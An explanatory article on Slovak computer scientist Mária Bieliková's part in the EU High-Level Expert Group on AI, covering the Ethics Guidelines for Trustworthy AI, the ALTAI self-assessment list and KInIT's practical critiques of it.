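# Mária Bieliková and the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

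## What the official record shows about the expert group and Bieliková's part in it

Mária Bieliková is a Slovak computer scientist who works on human-computer interaction, user modelling and trustworthy AI. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed her to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), the independent advisory group that wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. She was then a full professor at the Slovak University of Technology in Bratislava and, according to the dates in her ITAPA biography, dean of its informatics faculty. In 2020 she co-founded the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent research institute in Bratislava, which she leads. She also chairs the Permanent Committee for Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI), which advises the Slovak ministry responsible for digital policy.

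Bieliková's membership of the AI HLEG is easy to document, but what she did there is much harder to establish because the group deliberated in confidence and published its reports collectively.

### The group and its mandate

In spring 2018 the European Commission was preparing a European strategy on AI. It wanted more investment in the technology and an ethical and legal framework that would make people willing to use it. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members*, published on 9 March 2018, gave the future group three tasks: to recommend policy for the medium and long term, to propose ethics guidelines, and to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone interested. The Commission noted in a footnote that the group's reports would not bind it to any follow-up.

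People could apply as individuals acting in the public interest, as representatives of an interest that several stakeholders shared, or on behalf of an organisation. The Commission asked for experience in AI or in a relevant field such as law, ethics or labour economics, and for good English. Individual applicants also had to be free of conflicts of interest. Members received travel expenses but no pay.

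The call was for up to 30 members. The European Commission received nearly 500 applications and announced 52 appointments on 14 June 2018 in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). It did not explain there why it appointed so many more than 30.

The group produced four main reports, which the European Commission lists on its page about the AI HLEG:

- The Ethics Guidelines of 8 April 2019, with seven requirements for AI systems.
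- The Policy and Investment Recommendations of 26 June 2019, with 33 recommendations to EU institutions and member states.
- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire that the group presented on 17 July 2020, as Wahl (2020), in *AI High-Level Expert Group Publishes Ethics Checklist*, reported.
- A paper, also of July 2020, on applying the recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

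The original plan included only the Guidelines and the Recommendations. In 2019 the Commission extended the group's mandate by a year, which gave the group time to pilot the Guidelines. The mandate ended in July 2020. The Commission drew on all four reports when it prepared the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets duties according to a system's risk, but the reports themselves are not law.

### Bieliková's documented part

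The European Commission's list of appointees described Bieliková as a professor from Bratislava. The Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list her among the 44 members present in Brussels on 27 June 2018, thirteen days after the group was announced. Eight members were absent. Members spent part of the day in small groups, discussing ethical principles in one session and Europe's competitiveness in another. The minutes attribute remarks to Commission officials and the new chair but to no other member, so they do not show what Bieliková said or whether she spoke.

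The most informative document is the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), an October slide deck prepared for a meeting in Helsinki. It split the writing of both planned reports among subgroups, each with two rapporteurs who led the drafting and had to deliver a section by 21 October. The rapporteurs for "Funding & Investment", a part of the policy report, were "Maria & Markus". The slides use first names throughout, but the identification is fairly safe because Bieliková was the only Maria in the group and Markus Noga, of the software company SAP, was the only Markus.

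The same pair appears in the European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), which set aside three hours for their subgroup in Brussels on 8 November. In its slides for that day, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the Commission told all members to join the core writing teams of two subgroups and said it needed "more written contributions". If Bieliková joined a second team, its subject is unknown. Agendas and slides only record plans, so they are good evidence of the job the group gave her but weaker evidence of how much of the text she wrote.

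Bieliková probably kept that job until the report came out, because assignments within the group seem to have been stable. All eight people whom the October slides name as rapporteurs for the Guidelines still held that role when the group published them in April 2019. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director-general of the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, led the subgroup on governance and regulation in October, and DIGITALEUROPE (2019) described her as co-rapporteur for the matching chapter when the Recommendations appeared. Funding and investment became a chapter of its own, the last of eight subject areas in the AI HLEG's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, but it is an inference that Bieliková and Noga saw it through.

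The official Slovak edition of the Guidelines, the AI HLEG's *Etické usmernenia pre dôveryhodnú umelú inteligenciu* (2019), lists Bieliková at the end among the members who produced the document. She is the only one with a Slovak affiliation. A note below the list names the nine members who acted as rapporteurs, and she is not one of them. Her documented drafting role was therefore in the investment report, although the Guidelines are better known and most relevant to her later work in Slovakia.

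It also suggests that she worked on the policy side of the group, which covered funding. The AI HLEG's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* assigned the Guidelines to one working group and the Recommendations to another, which handled policy. The division was not strict, though, since Bonefeld-Dahl and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum were rapporteurs for both reports.

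KInIT's profile *Maria Bielikova* calls her "co-author of reports on trustworthy AI". This is accurate in the sense that every member of the expert group was a co-author. The profile does not specify which reports or what she contributed, and the published papers do not attribute individual passages to anyone.

Bieliková does not seem to have published an account of the drafting, but at least one colleague did. Sabine Theresia Köszegi, a professor of labour science at TU Wien, wrote in the magazine *ERCIM News* in early 2019 that the discussions were "intense, difficult and at times emotional". She attributed this to the mix of disciplines and interests in the group and did not describe what individual members had argued.

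### What a name on a report commits a member to

Under the group's rules, members were to adopt reports by consensus "as far as possible". If they could not agree, a simple majority decided, and anyone who had voted against or abstained could attach a written explanation. The whole group had to adopt each report, whichever working group had prepared it. Bieliková therefore shared formal responsibility for the Guidelines, even if she spent her drafting time on investment.

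Members took on more responsibility for the final version than for the draft of December 2018. In the draft, which circulates online as the AI HLEG's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the group stated that the text was "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points". In the final version, the listed members support the overall framework for trustworthy AI, though they do not necessarily agree with every statement.

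It is therefore fair to attribute to Bieliková the general view that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and that the seven requirements are a sensible way to get there, but not to present a particular sentence from the Guidelines as her opinion.

Membership also left room for open criticism. Fanny Hidvegi of the digital rights organisation Access Now sat in the group. When the Recommendations came out, Access Now published *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, which said they fell short on human rights and called for concrete policies "instead of the promotion of so-called 'trustworthy AI'".

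### The dispute over industry influence

The sharpest criticism came from EUobserver's investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). Its reporters counted 26 business representatives among 56 members and found few ethicists. They also found that at least nine of the academic and civil-society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Commissioner Thierry Breton, answering a parliamentary question in January 2022, put the final membership at 50 (European Commission, 2022).

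| Members | European Commission | EUobserver |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 (46%) | 26 (46%) |
| Academia | 17 (34%) | 21 (38%) |
| Civil society | 6 (12%) | 6 (11%) |
| Public bodies | 4 (8%) | 3 (5%) |
| Total | 50 | 56 |

The totals most likely differ because membership changed. Breton counted the people in place at the end and explained that the Commission had filled vacancies from a reserve list. EUobserver seems to have counted everyone who ever belonged. Between the first meeting and April 2019, four members left and three joined, so 55 people had belonged to the group by then. EUobserver also says that both Airbus and BMW had seats. The Airbus member joined after the first meeting, and the April 2019 list included nobody from BMW, which fits a cumulative count. Breton and EUobserver may have classified a few people differently, which would explain the small difference in their counts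 for public bodies.

Industry held 46% of the seats, whichever count is used. The disagreement is over whether that was too much for a group writing ethics guidelines. Breton defended this share by saying that the group also had to advise on investment, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. His argument is reasonable for the policy report but less convincing for the Guidelines, because the whole group adopted those as well.

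Members disagreed about the group's diversity. Bonefeld-Dahl praised it as very diverse, but Thiébault Weber, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told EUobserver that six civil-society members was "very, very low" and that "we don't even know the criteria" for selection. He was mostly wrong about the criteria, since the call for applications had a chapter on them, but they were broad and left the Commission a great deal of discretion in choosing 52 people from nearly 500 applications. Citing internal documents, EUobserver also reported that the Commission had at first planned for more civil-society experts and fewer from companies.

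EUobserver singled out two academics when discussing conflicts of interest. The philosopher Luciano Floridi led an Oxford laboratory that received funding from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both denied that the money had affected their advice. The Commission refused to release members' declarations, citing personal data, so outsiders cannot check what members disclosed. The article mentions neither Bieliková nor her university.

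### The missing red lines

"Red lines" were uses of AI that the EU would prohibit. At the first meeting, members already raised concerns about military systems and discussed setting limits on what people should do with AI. By October 2018 the plan for the Guidelines had a chapter called "Red Lines", with the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando as rapporteurs. Their subgroup was still on the agenda on 8 November. The published Guidelines have no such chapter and end with examples of opportunities and "critical concerns", a milder category that leaves readers to decide what should follow.

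Metzinger told EUobserver that industry forced the change. He said the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. According to Metzinger, industry representatives had said, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

The Commission's papers confirm that the group planned the chapter and later dropped it, but not the ultimatum. EUobserver printed no reply from Ala-Pietilä on this point, and Bonefeld-Dahl and Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, did not answer its requests for comment. The official papers do partly support another of the article's stories. Members told EUobserver that they had argued over whether to draft in Google Docs and had settled on a different system, and the Helsinki slides list Google Docs as optional and the Commission's own platform as mandatory. This makes the reporting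 somewhat more credible overall, but Metzinger's account of why the chapter was dropped still rests mainly on his own word. He remained on the Guidelines' list of members and rapporteurs, and the published text includes no dissenting statement.

The group returned to the subject two months later in the Recommendations, where it called on stakeholders to "define red lines", as IIEA's *An EU Approach to AI* noted, while also warning against too much regulation. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, from fellow member Catelijne Muller's Dutch organisation ALLAI, lists monitoring and restricting automated lethal weapons among the proposals. But Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who had been a rapporteur on regulation, told EUobserver that the recommendations on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down".

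There is no known statement by Bieliková on red lines in the Guidelines or on the balance between industry and civil society in the group. Her name on the final text does not show her position on either issue, since Metzinger's is there too. CERAI later made proposals to lawmakers on prohibited uses, but these are not evidence of what she argued in Brussels in 2018.

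## The Ethics Guidelines, the seven requirements and the ALTAI questions

By 2018 several governments and organisations had already written ethical principles for AI, and the AI HLEG wanted to produce something more practical. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, explained in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that voluntary guidelines could otherwise become an empty public-relations exercise. The text that Bieliková and her colleagues signed in April 2019 therefore begins with general ideas and ends with questions that a development team can answer about its own system.

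### Components, principles and requirements

At the most general level, the Guidelines define trustworthy AI by three components. The system must be lawful (it complies with the laws that apply to it), ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust. Robustness is partly technical and partly social, since a system built with good intentions can still cause harm by accident. The practical guidance covers only ethics and robustness. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* that nobody should treat the Guidelines as legal advice.

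In the first chapter, the group derives four ethical principles from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means people can understand how a system reaches its results and can hold someone to account for them. In its 2018 draft, the group had illustrated this kind of derivation with human dignity. If every person has inherent worth, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, so developers should obtain informed consent.

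The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines them roughly as follows:

- Human agency and oversight: the system should help people make informed decisions, and developers must decide how humans will supervise it. A person may be able to intervene in every decision, may intervene during design and monitor the system in operation, or may oversee its use more broadly with the power to switch it off.
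- Technical robustness and safety: the system should be secure, accurate and reliable, and its results should be reproducible. Developers need a fallback plan in case something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: developers must protect personal data, check the quality and integrity of all the data they use, and control who has access.
- Transparency: developers should make decisions traceable and explain them in a way that suits the person concerned. People must know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
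- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers must avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities, and involve stakeholders throughout its life.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers should consider the effects on society, future generations and the environment, including other living beings.
- Accountability: someone must be responsible for the system and its results. Developers should make audits possible, and people whom the system harms need an accessible way to seek redress.

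Some critics objected to the word "trustworthy" because they believed only people can deserve trust. The group responded by adding a paragraph explaining that trustworthiness also concerns the people and processes around a system. The philosophical dispute continues, and *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) still describes it as a "non-trivial assumption" that people can trust an AI system as such. The dispute matters fairly little in practice for the seven requirements, since most of them concern what an organisation does rather than what the software is.

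### What to do when requirements conflict

Developers cannot always meet all seven requirements at once. A team that wants to find and correct bias may need sensitive data about people, which reduces their privacy. Greater transparency can also help people misuse a system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI gave both examples in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). It told developers to document and communicate such trade-offs, but admitted that there was "no set way" to handle tensions between principles.

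People who commented on the draft asked for more help, and the group added a section on trade-offs. As *Trustworthiness of voting advice applications in Europe* summarises the advice, developers should identify, evaluate, document and communicate conflicts throughout the system's life. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, so developers may not balance them against other goals. If no trade-off is ethically acceptable, work on the system "should not proceed in that form", a passage Smuha quotes.

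With the red-lines chapter gone, this is probably the closest the Guidelines come to a prohibition. It is weak because the organisation that wants to build the system also decides whether a trade-off is acceptable. In the bias example, one company could collect data on applicants' ethnicity to test its system, and another could refuse to on privacy grounds. Both could document their reasons and claim to have followed the Guidelines.

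### From the December draft to the April text

The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments for six weeks. More than 500 people and organisations responded, and representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019. The group finished the text in March and published it on 8 April. The draft is still available, so readers can check the main changes.

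| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | "Ethical purpose", which included obeying the law; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | Beneficence; non-maleficence; autonomy; justice; explicability | Respect for human autonomy; prevention of harm; fairness; explicability |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| Conflicts | Advice to document and communicate them | A section on trade-offs, including when to stop |
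| Geographical aim | Trustworthy AI "made in Europe" | All AI applied in Europe, wherever it comes from |

The group changed the components in response to the most serious criticism. Many commenters said the draft mixed up law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force separated the document's legal duties from its ethical ones. The group also gave more emphasis to the draft's statement that the Guidelines were no substitute for regulation.

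Smuha argues that critics of the Guidelines' voluntary status blamed the wrong people, because the Commission had asked the group for non-binding guidelines. That is a fair defence of the members, but it leaves open whether the Commission should have asked for something else. The group's Recommendations of June 2019 are better evidence against the charge of ethics-washing. In them, the group called for the EU to explore binding rules on the group's "critical concerns" and to consider mandatory traceability and auditability for systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

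The group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven without dropping any. It merged human oversight with respect for autonomy, robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, and non-discrimination with "design for all", the draft's term for accessibility. Transparency and accountability remained separate requirements. The seventh, societal and environmental well-being, had no direct counterpart among the ten. It seems to have taken over some of the content of beneficence, the principle of doing good, which the draft linked to sustainability and the common good.

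The group dropped only one principle, beneficence. Smuha lists it among the most controversial topics, together with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could learn any intellectual task a human can. She adds that members often did not split by industry, academia and civil society on such topics. This complicates EUobserver's reporting, which suggests that companies were on one side and everyone else on the other, although her examples do not include the red lines.

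In its draft, the group listed self-improving AGI, artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents (systems that make and act on their own moral judgements) as possible long-term concerns, and noted that members disagreed about them. Commenters in the consultation were just as divided. According to Smuha, members were still debating the subject in the last hour of their last meeting before they adopted the text.

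Inside Privacy's legal blog post *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) took a similar view of the revision as a whole, finding the final version more streamlined than the draft and more detailed on existing legislation and on competing ethical requirements.

### The pilot of the assessment list

The third chapter of the Guidelines is a list of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements. The group had promised in the draft to show how the list worked on several specific uses of AI, but it ran out of time. Members did not want to release an untested list as final, so they proposed a pilot, and the Commission agreed.

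The pilot began on 26 June 2019. By then, more than 300 organisations had expressed interest, according to AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019), which reproduces the Commission's announcement. Until 1 December they could give feedback in an online survey or on the European AI Alliance forum. The group also held in-depth interviews with selected organisations to learn about the problems of particular sectors. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) puts the number of participants at over 350, but it is unclear from this figure how many of them tried the list on a real system.

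Participants wanted improvements to the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes the resulting changes. The group shortened the list, made the wording simpler and more consistent, and removed adjectives open to different interpretations. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations and added jumps so that users could skip questions made irrelevant by their earlier answers.

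The group also said it had avoided overlapping questions, but it only partly succeeded. When Borg and colleagues worked through ALTAI for a driver-assistance system, they found that most of the accountability questions repeated points from the sections on robustness or transparency.

The aim of tailoring the list also remained largely unfulfilled. Smuha wrote in 2019 that the group did not consider a one-size-fits-all approach appropriate for putting the requirements into practice, and that the pilot would give it time to prepare a more tailored list. ALTAI is still one general list, which organisations have to tailor themselves by selecting or adding questions to suit their sector. Borg and colleagues recommended that task forces of ethicists and engineers develop versions for particular fields.

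### How ALTAI works

An organisation should begin with a fundamental rights impact assessment, which checks whether the system could interfere with people's basic rights. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* suggests questions in four areas: discrimination, the rights of the child, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly. Most have follow-up questions about procedures. On discrimination, for example, the team considers whether it has processes to test for bias, and then whether it has processes to correct it.

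The main questionnaire has a section for each of the seven requirements. It has 69 main questions in Borg and colleagues' numbering, many with sub-questions. Of the 69, 21 are on technical robustness and safety and only five are on transparency. Some questions establish what kind of system is being assessed, while others ask what the organisation has done about a risk.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends that the list be filled in by a team that includes developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement staff and the employees who will use the system. This is sensible because few people could answer questions on both cyberattacks and working conditions. The team can use a PDF or a web tool developed by Barry O'Sullivan and colleagues at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Ireland.

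The web tool marks in blue the questions whose answers contribute to recommendations, and in red the places where the team rates its own compliance with a requirement. At the end it produces a list of recommendations and a spider diagram with an axis for each of the seven requirements. Only the organisation can see these results.

*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) notes that users of the tool do not learn how much each question counts toward the scores or what happens to their written answers. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* describes a team's assessment of its own system. Human agency and societal well-being scored lower than the other requirements, but the team received no recommendations on either.

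### An illustration: screening job applicants

Suppose a company builds a system that reads CVs and ranks job applicants for a recruiter. Three ALTAI questions, which Radclyffe and colleagues reproduce, are especially relevant here. The company and its answers are invented.

The first question is whether the company has established "a strategy or a set of procedures to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". If not, the team has found a gap, and the tool may recommend filling it. If so, the procedure may still not work, and its success depends partly on what the company means by fairness. Elsewhere in the same section, the team has to say which definition it uses, but as Borg and colleagues complain, ALTAI proposes none.

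Whether a system counts as fair can depend on the definition of fairness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified, and the system shortlists 30 men and 20 women, all of them qualified. Qualified men and women have the same 50% chance, so the system is fair if fairness means equal chances for qualified applicants. But it fails a test that requires equal selection rates, because it shortlists 30% of all the men and only 20% of all the women. The company can choose either definition and still answer that it has one.

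The second question is, "Did you explain the decision(s) of the AI system to the users?" The user of this system is the recruiter, so the company can truthfully answer yes if the recruiter can see why one candidate ranks above another, even if rejected applicants never receive an explanation. A hurried team could stop there, but a careful one would consider the applicants too, particularly because the Guidelines call for explanations suited to the person concerned.

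The third question is, "Did you ensure that the AI system can be audited by independent third parties?" To answer yes, the company would need records that an outsider could examine, such as the training data, the versions of the model and the rankings it produced. Keeping these records would be an improvement if the company had not done so before. But the question is only about whether an audit is possible, so the company can answer yes without commissioning one.

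The preliminary question about discrimination is perhaps the most important one for a hiring system, but the answer has no effect on the diagram. Radclyffe and colleagues criticise this because a system that violates fundamental rights could still score well. They call it an "urgent oversight" and want the next version of the tool to include the rights assessment in the score.

### What a completed questionnaire can establish

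ALTAI is a voluntary self-assessment. The AI HLEG states that its members do not guarantee that a system assessed with the tool meets the seven requirements. Its pilot version had also warned that compliance with the list was not evidence of legal compliance. The AI Act refers to the Guidelines in its recitals, but this does not make an ALTAI result a certification.

Radclyffe and colleagues still regard ALTAI as a significant step forward, mainly because it moves the discussion from principles to procedures and gives organisations that do not know where to start a list of things to improve. Self-assessment is also cheap and easy to arrange. These are good reasons to use ALTAI inside a company, where the team has little to gain from deceiving itself.

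They are much less persuasive as reasons for outsiders to rely on the result. Radclyffe and colleagues compare self-assessment to marking one's own homework and expect independent auditors to be necessary. They also point out that the tool ignores how dangerous a system is, so software for allocating aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software for flying the aeroplane. The tool does not adjust for the size of the organisation either. A start-up may get a low score that is reasonable for its stage of development, and then have little incentive to publish it.

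There is no public record of all the organisations that have completed ALTAI. The OECD's catalogue of AI tools has an entry for it, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which lists no use cases. This is weak evidence of low uptake, because organisations have to submit use cases and several published assessments exist. Results are confidential by default, so a company that says it has completed ALTAI tells the public very little unless it also publishes its answers and supporting evidence.

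## What happened when ALTAI was applied to real systems

Most of the public evidence about ALTAI in practice comes from researchers who have written about using it themselves, including those at KInIT, whose ethics team has led several companies through the questions. In July 2022, Bieliková and five colleagues presented a position paper on that experience, *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Gavornik, Podroužek et al., 2022), at a workshop in Vienna. They recommended keeping ALTAI as the core of an ethics-based assessment, a structured process in which a team checks a system against ethical principles and plans changes. But they thought the list fell short in three areas, and they proposed an extra step for each.

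### Three additions to the questionnaire

KInIT's team thinks an assessment should start with a map of stakeholders. ALTAI has a section on stakeholder participation, but it mostly distinguishes only between end users, "subjects" and society. The team separates direct stakeholders, who design, use or manage the system, from indirect ones, whom the system affects later or less visibly. It then places each group on a four-segment grid according to how much benefit or harm the group can expect and how aware the group is of this. The company plans its communication with each segment separately.

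In the invented hiring example, the company could answer ALTAI's question about explanations without considering rejected applicants. On KInIT's grid, these applicants would probably appear as a group with a lot at stake and little awareness of the system, which would make them harder to overlook.

The next addition is a map of data flows. ALTAI includes a question about whether the team considered the privacy implications of its data over the system's life cycle. Gavornik and colleagues had often found that such questions didn't help teams identify specific problems. They suggest drawing where the data comes from, where it goes and whom it concerns, and noting whether each source is reliable and each use fair. They also point out that the answers can change over time. People may have accepted the collection of public data from the internet a few years ago but object to it now.

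The last addition is a matrix of risks and countermeasures. ALTAI's web tool produces recommendations such as "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system", which do not specify what a developer should build. KInIT therefore uses the questions to start a discussion in which the team names concrete risks. For each risk, the team records who is most affected, how likely the risk is, how severe the impact would be and what type of action the organisation can take, and then adds a countermeasure.

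A company can reuse some of this work to meet legal duties. EU data protection law, for example, requires organisations to describe any data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and to assess its risks, before they start it. The authors also hoped that the extended list could be a starting point for conformity assessments under the AI Act, then still a proposal. As *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* notes, Recital 165 of the final text only encourages providers of high-risk systems to voluntarily adopt further requirements inspired by the Guidelines.

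### The facial-recognition matrix

The paper includes part of a matrix for a facial recognition system but does not name the product. It may be SmartFace, used for access control and surveillance, since KInIT's *Innovatrics* describes ALTAI-guided workshops with SmartFace's Slovak maker.

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood (1–5) | Impact (1–5) | Action | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
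| Forced recognition: people have no alternative to biometric identification | People the cameras capture, informed or not | 5 | 4 | Influence | Best-practice guidelines for integrators, such as separate entrances |
| Lack of awareness: people do not know why the system is there | People the cameras capture; society | 4 | 4 | Act | Inform people before they enter, and explain what to expect before they opt in |
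| Over-reliance: operators trust the machine over their own judgement | Operators; third-party integrators | 4 | 3 | Influence | Training on edge cases; guidelines on accuracy |

The risk with the highest scores is not the one marked for the most direct action. Forced recognition scores at least as high as lack of awareness on both scales, but it is marked "Influence", while lack of awareness is marked "Act". Over-reliance, which scores no higher than lack of awareness on either scale, is also marked "Influence". Multiplying the two scores, which the paper does not do, gives 20 for forced recognition, 16 for lack of awareness and 12 for over-reliance.

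The category depends on what the organisation can do. The authors treat this as a separate dimension, although they do not define the two labels, "Influence" and "Act". The countermeasures suggest that "Influence" applies when somebody else makes the decision. A software vendor cannot build a second entrance to a customer's office, so it writes guidelines for the integrators who install the system. It also cannot make operators think for themselves, but it can train them. "Act" seems to mean that the vendor can address the risk directly, by informing people. This is debatable, because the customer would presumably have to put up the sign at the door. Another team might have chosen "Influence" for all three.

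Forced recognition is the most serious of the three risks, and its countermeasure is a set of guidelines that integrators can ignore. The published part of the matrix has no column for how likely or harmful a risk would still be after the countermeasure, so readers cannot tell whether the guidelines would be enough. Still, the matrix shows the problem, which a general recommendation to respect human autonomy would not.

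### Ethics shopping, bluewashing and outside help

Gavornik and colleagues warn that organisations can misuse ethical assessments for "ethics shopping" and "bluewashing", terms they take from Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the AI HLEG. Ethics shopping means choosing the principles that require the least change, and bluewashing means pretending to be ethical through superficial measures or unsupported claims. They think ALTAI partly contributes to both practices because its questions are vague and its recommendations general.

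Their remedy is to tie each principle to a specific risk and a countermeasure in the system's design, and to bring in third-party facilitators who can explain what an ambiguous question means for a particular product and help the team with trade-offs between requirements. The researchers still had no good way to involve the people most affected by a system, and they warn against reducing ethics to procedures and checklists.

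It is unusual for a member of the group that wrote the list to criticise it after using it, and Bieliková had no obvious reason to make ALTAI look worse than it was. However, KInIT could benefit from the paper's recommendation of outside facilitation, because it provides that kind of service. Six people made the criticism jointly, so it is unclear which parts came from her.

The larger weakness is the lack of data. The paper refers to "numerous" assessments without giving a number. It does not compare teams that used the extended method with teams that used ALTAI alone, or measure whether the systems improved. It is decent evidence that experienced facilitators found ALTAI insufficient by itself, but it does not establish that the three additions lead to safer or fairer systems.

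### What KInIT found at individual companies

KInIT's *ELV.AI* is the most detailed public account of a KInIT assessment. It covers a Slovak service that combines AI with human moderators to hide harmful comments on social media. Four facilitators met seven of the company's staff six times between April and September of an unspecified year. The company already had several worries, including censorship, unfair classification of users and clients trusting the AI too much.

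On the stakeholder grid, management and the human annotators ranked high on both impact and awareness. Clients, moderators and social media users ranked high on impact but low on awareness. The team's final list included two "very high" and 18 "high" risks. Most of the issues, such as hiding too many comments or processing data about minors, concerned robustness, transparency and privacy.

Elv.ai's chief technical officer said the process had helped the company define concerns it could not previously pin down. That is believable, and it is what facilitation is meant to do. However, the participants whose roles KInIT lists were all executives, and KInIT advised the company to check the results with affected groups afterwards. KInIT does not report whether Elv.ai did so or how many of the 20 most serious risks the company reduced.

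KInIT's *Seesame* covers a sentiment analysis tool that KInIT developed with a public relations agency. The workshops produced tasks for the developers' list of planned work, and the agency's representative said the team now considered more than legal compliance. This is useful evidence that an assessment can lead to concrete tasks, but it was hardly an outside review, because KInIT had helped to build the tool.

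### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have made KInIT's main complaints too. Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes automatically for pedestrians. A radar detects an object ahead, and a neural network checks the camera image for a person. Two authors drafted answers to the questionnaire, two more refined them with attention to ethics, and four authors from industry reviewed the result.

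An ALTAI question about over-reliance led the team to propose a dashboard light that tells drivers whether SMIRK can work in the current conditions. For robustness and safety, the team expected existing automotive certification to cover most of what ALTAI requires, so the list may add less in industries that already have strict standards. The company in the study is fictional, and many of the answers describe what a conscientious supplier would do.

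Borg and colleagues also set aside the whole section on societal and environmental well-being, because a supplier on its own cannot deal with the consequences of automated driving. Under KInIT's method, a risk that a company cannot control would stay in the matrix under "Influence", and the team would have to consider whom it could persuade. KInIT's approach seems better here, since otherwise every firm in a supply chain could say the same problem was somebody else's responsibility.

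Z-Inspection, a voluntary assessment process that Zicari leads, goes further than KInIT in checking what developers say. Zicari describes ALTAI as a static checklist that does not validate claims or account for changes in a system over time. In Z-Inspection, a team of technical, legal, ethical and subject experts studies how people will use the system and collects the claims made about it. The team then looks for evidence, such as test results or clinical trials, and treats a claim without evidence as an assumption and a possible risk. Only after this does it link the problems to the seven requirements.

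Teams have used this process on software that recognises cardiac arrest in emergency calls and, in a six-month Dutch pilot, on an algorithm that maps heathland from satellite images. The process is more demanding than a questionnaire, but Zicari acknowledges that it still depends on the owner's good faith.

*ETAPAS and ALTAI*, a policy brief from an EU-funded project on technology in public administration, draws on a review of 26 papers and feedback from other EU projects that had used ALTAI. Those users valued having a common framework, but said the questionnaire led most respondents to answer defensively and that people skipped many questions. They wanted external reviewers to cross-check the results. They also found that small companies may lack the expertise to answer properly.

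The comparison is not neutral, because the ETAPAS project has its own assessment tool and the brief rates that tool above ALTAI on most of the points where the two differ. The brief is also inconsistent, reporting complaints that ALTAI's guidelines waste time but later counting speed among ALTAI's advantages. The users' remarks about defensive answers are more valuable because the project had no need to invent the behaviour they describe, although the brief does not give the number of respondents.

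All these groups agree with KInIT that teams must adapt ALTAI to their own setting, and Z-Inspection and ETAPAS share its view that self-assessment needs outsiders. But their conclusions are not fully independent, because the ETAPAS review includes the driver-assistance study and a Z-Inspection paper, and KInIT's paper cites both. KInIT, Z-Inspection and ETAPAS also each offer an alternative to using ALTAI alone.

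### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly repeat the complaint about practicality. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), based on interviews with people in industry, found that companies widely accept the Guidelines in theory but struggle to implement them. *E-LENS* (2025) also reports that ALTAI lacks recommendations that industry can act on, but it cites an earlier review for this rather than a new test.

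The ALTAI assessment of AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from panoramic dental X-rays, is a good example of what can go wrong. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) reports that AgeX's lowest scores, out of five, were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response to the first, the developers added a disclaimer to the software affirming their respect for human autonomy. For the second, they discussed the need to monitor and reduce environmental impact. They decided that the other five areas needed no changes.

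A disclaimer does little to help a user notice or correct a wrong age estimate, and it comes close to the superficial measures KInIT had warned about, though there is no reason to think the developers were insincere. A facilitator with a risk matrix would probably have pressed the team to say which user might rely on a wrong age and what the consequences would be.

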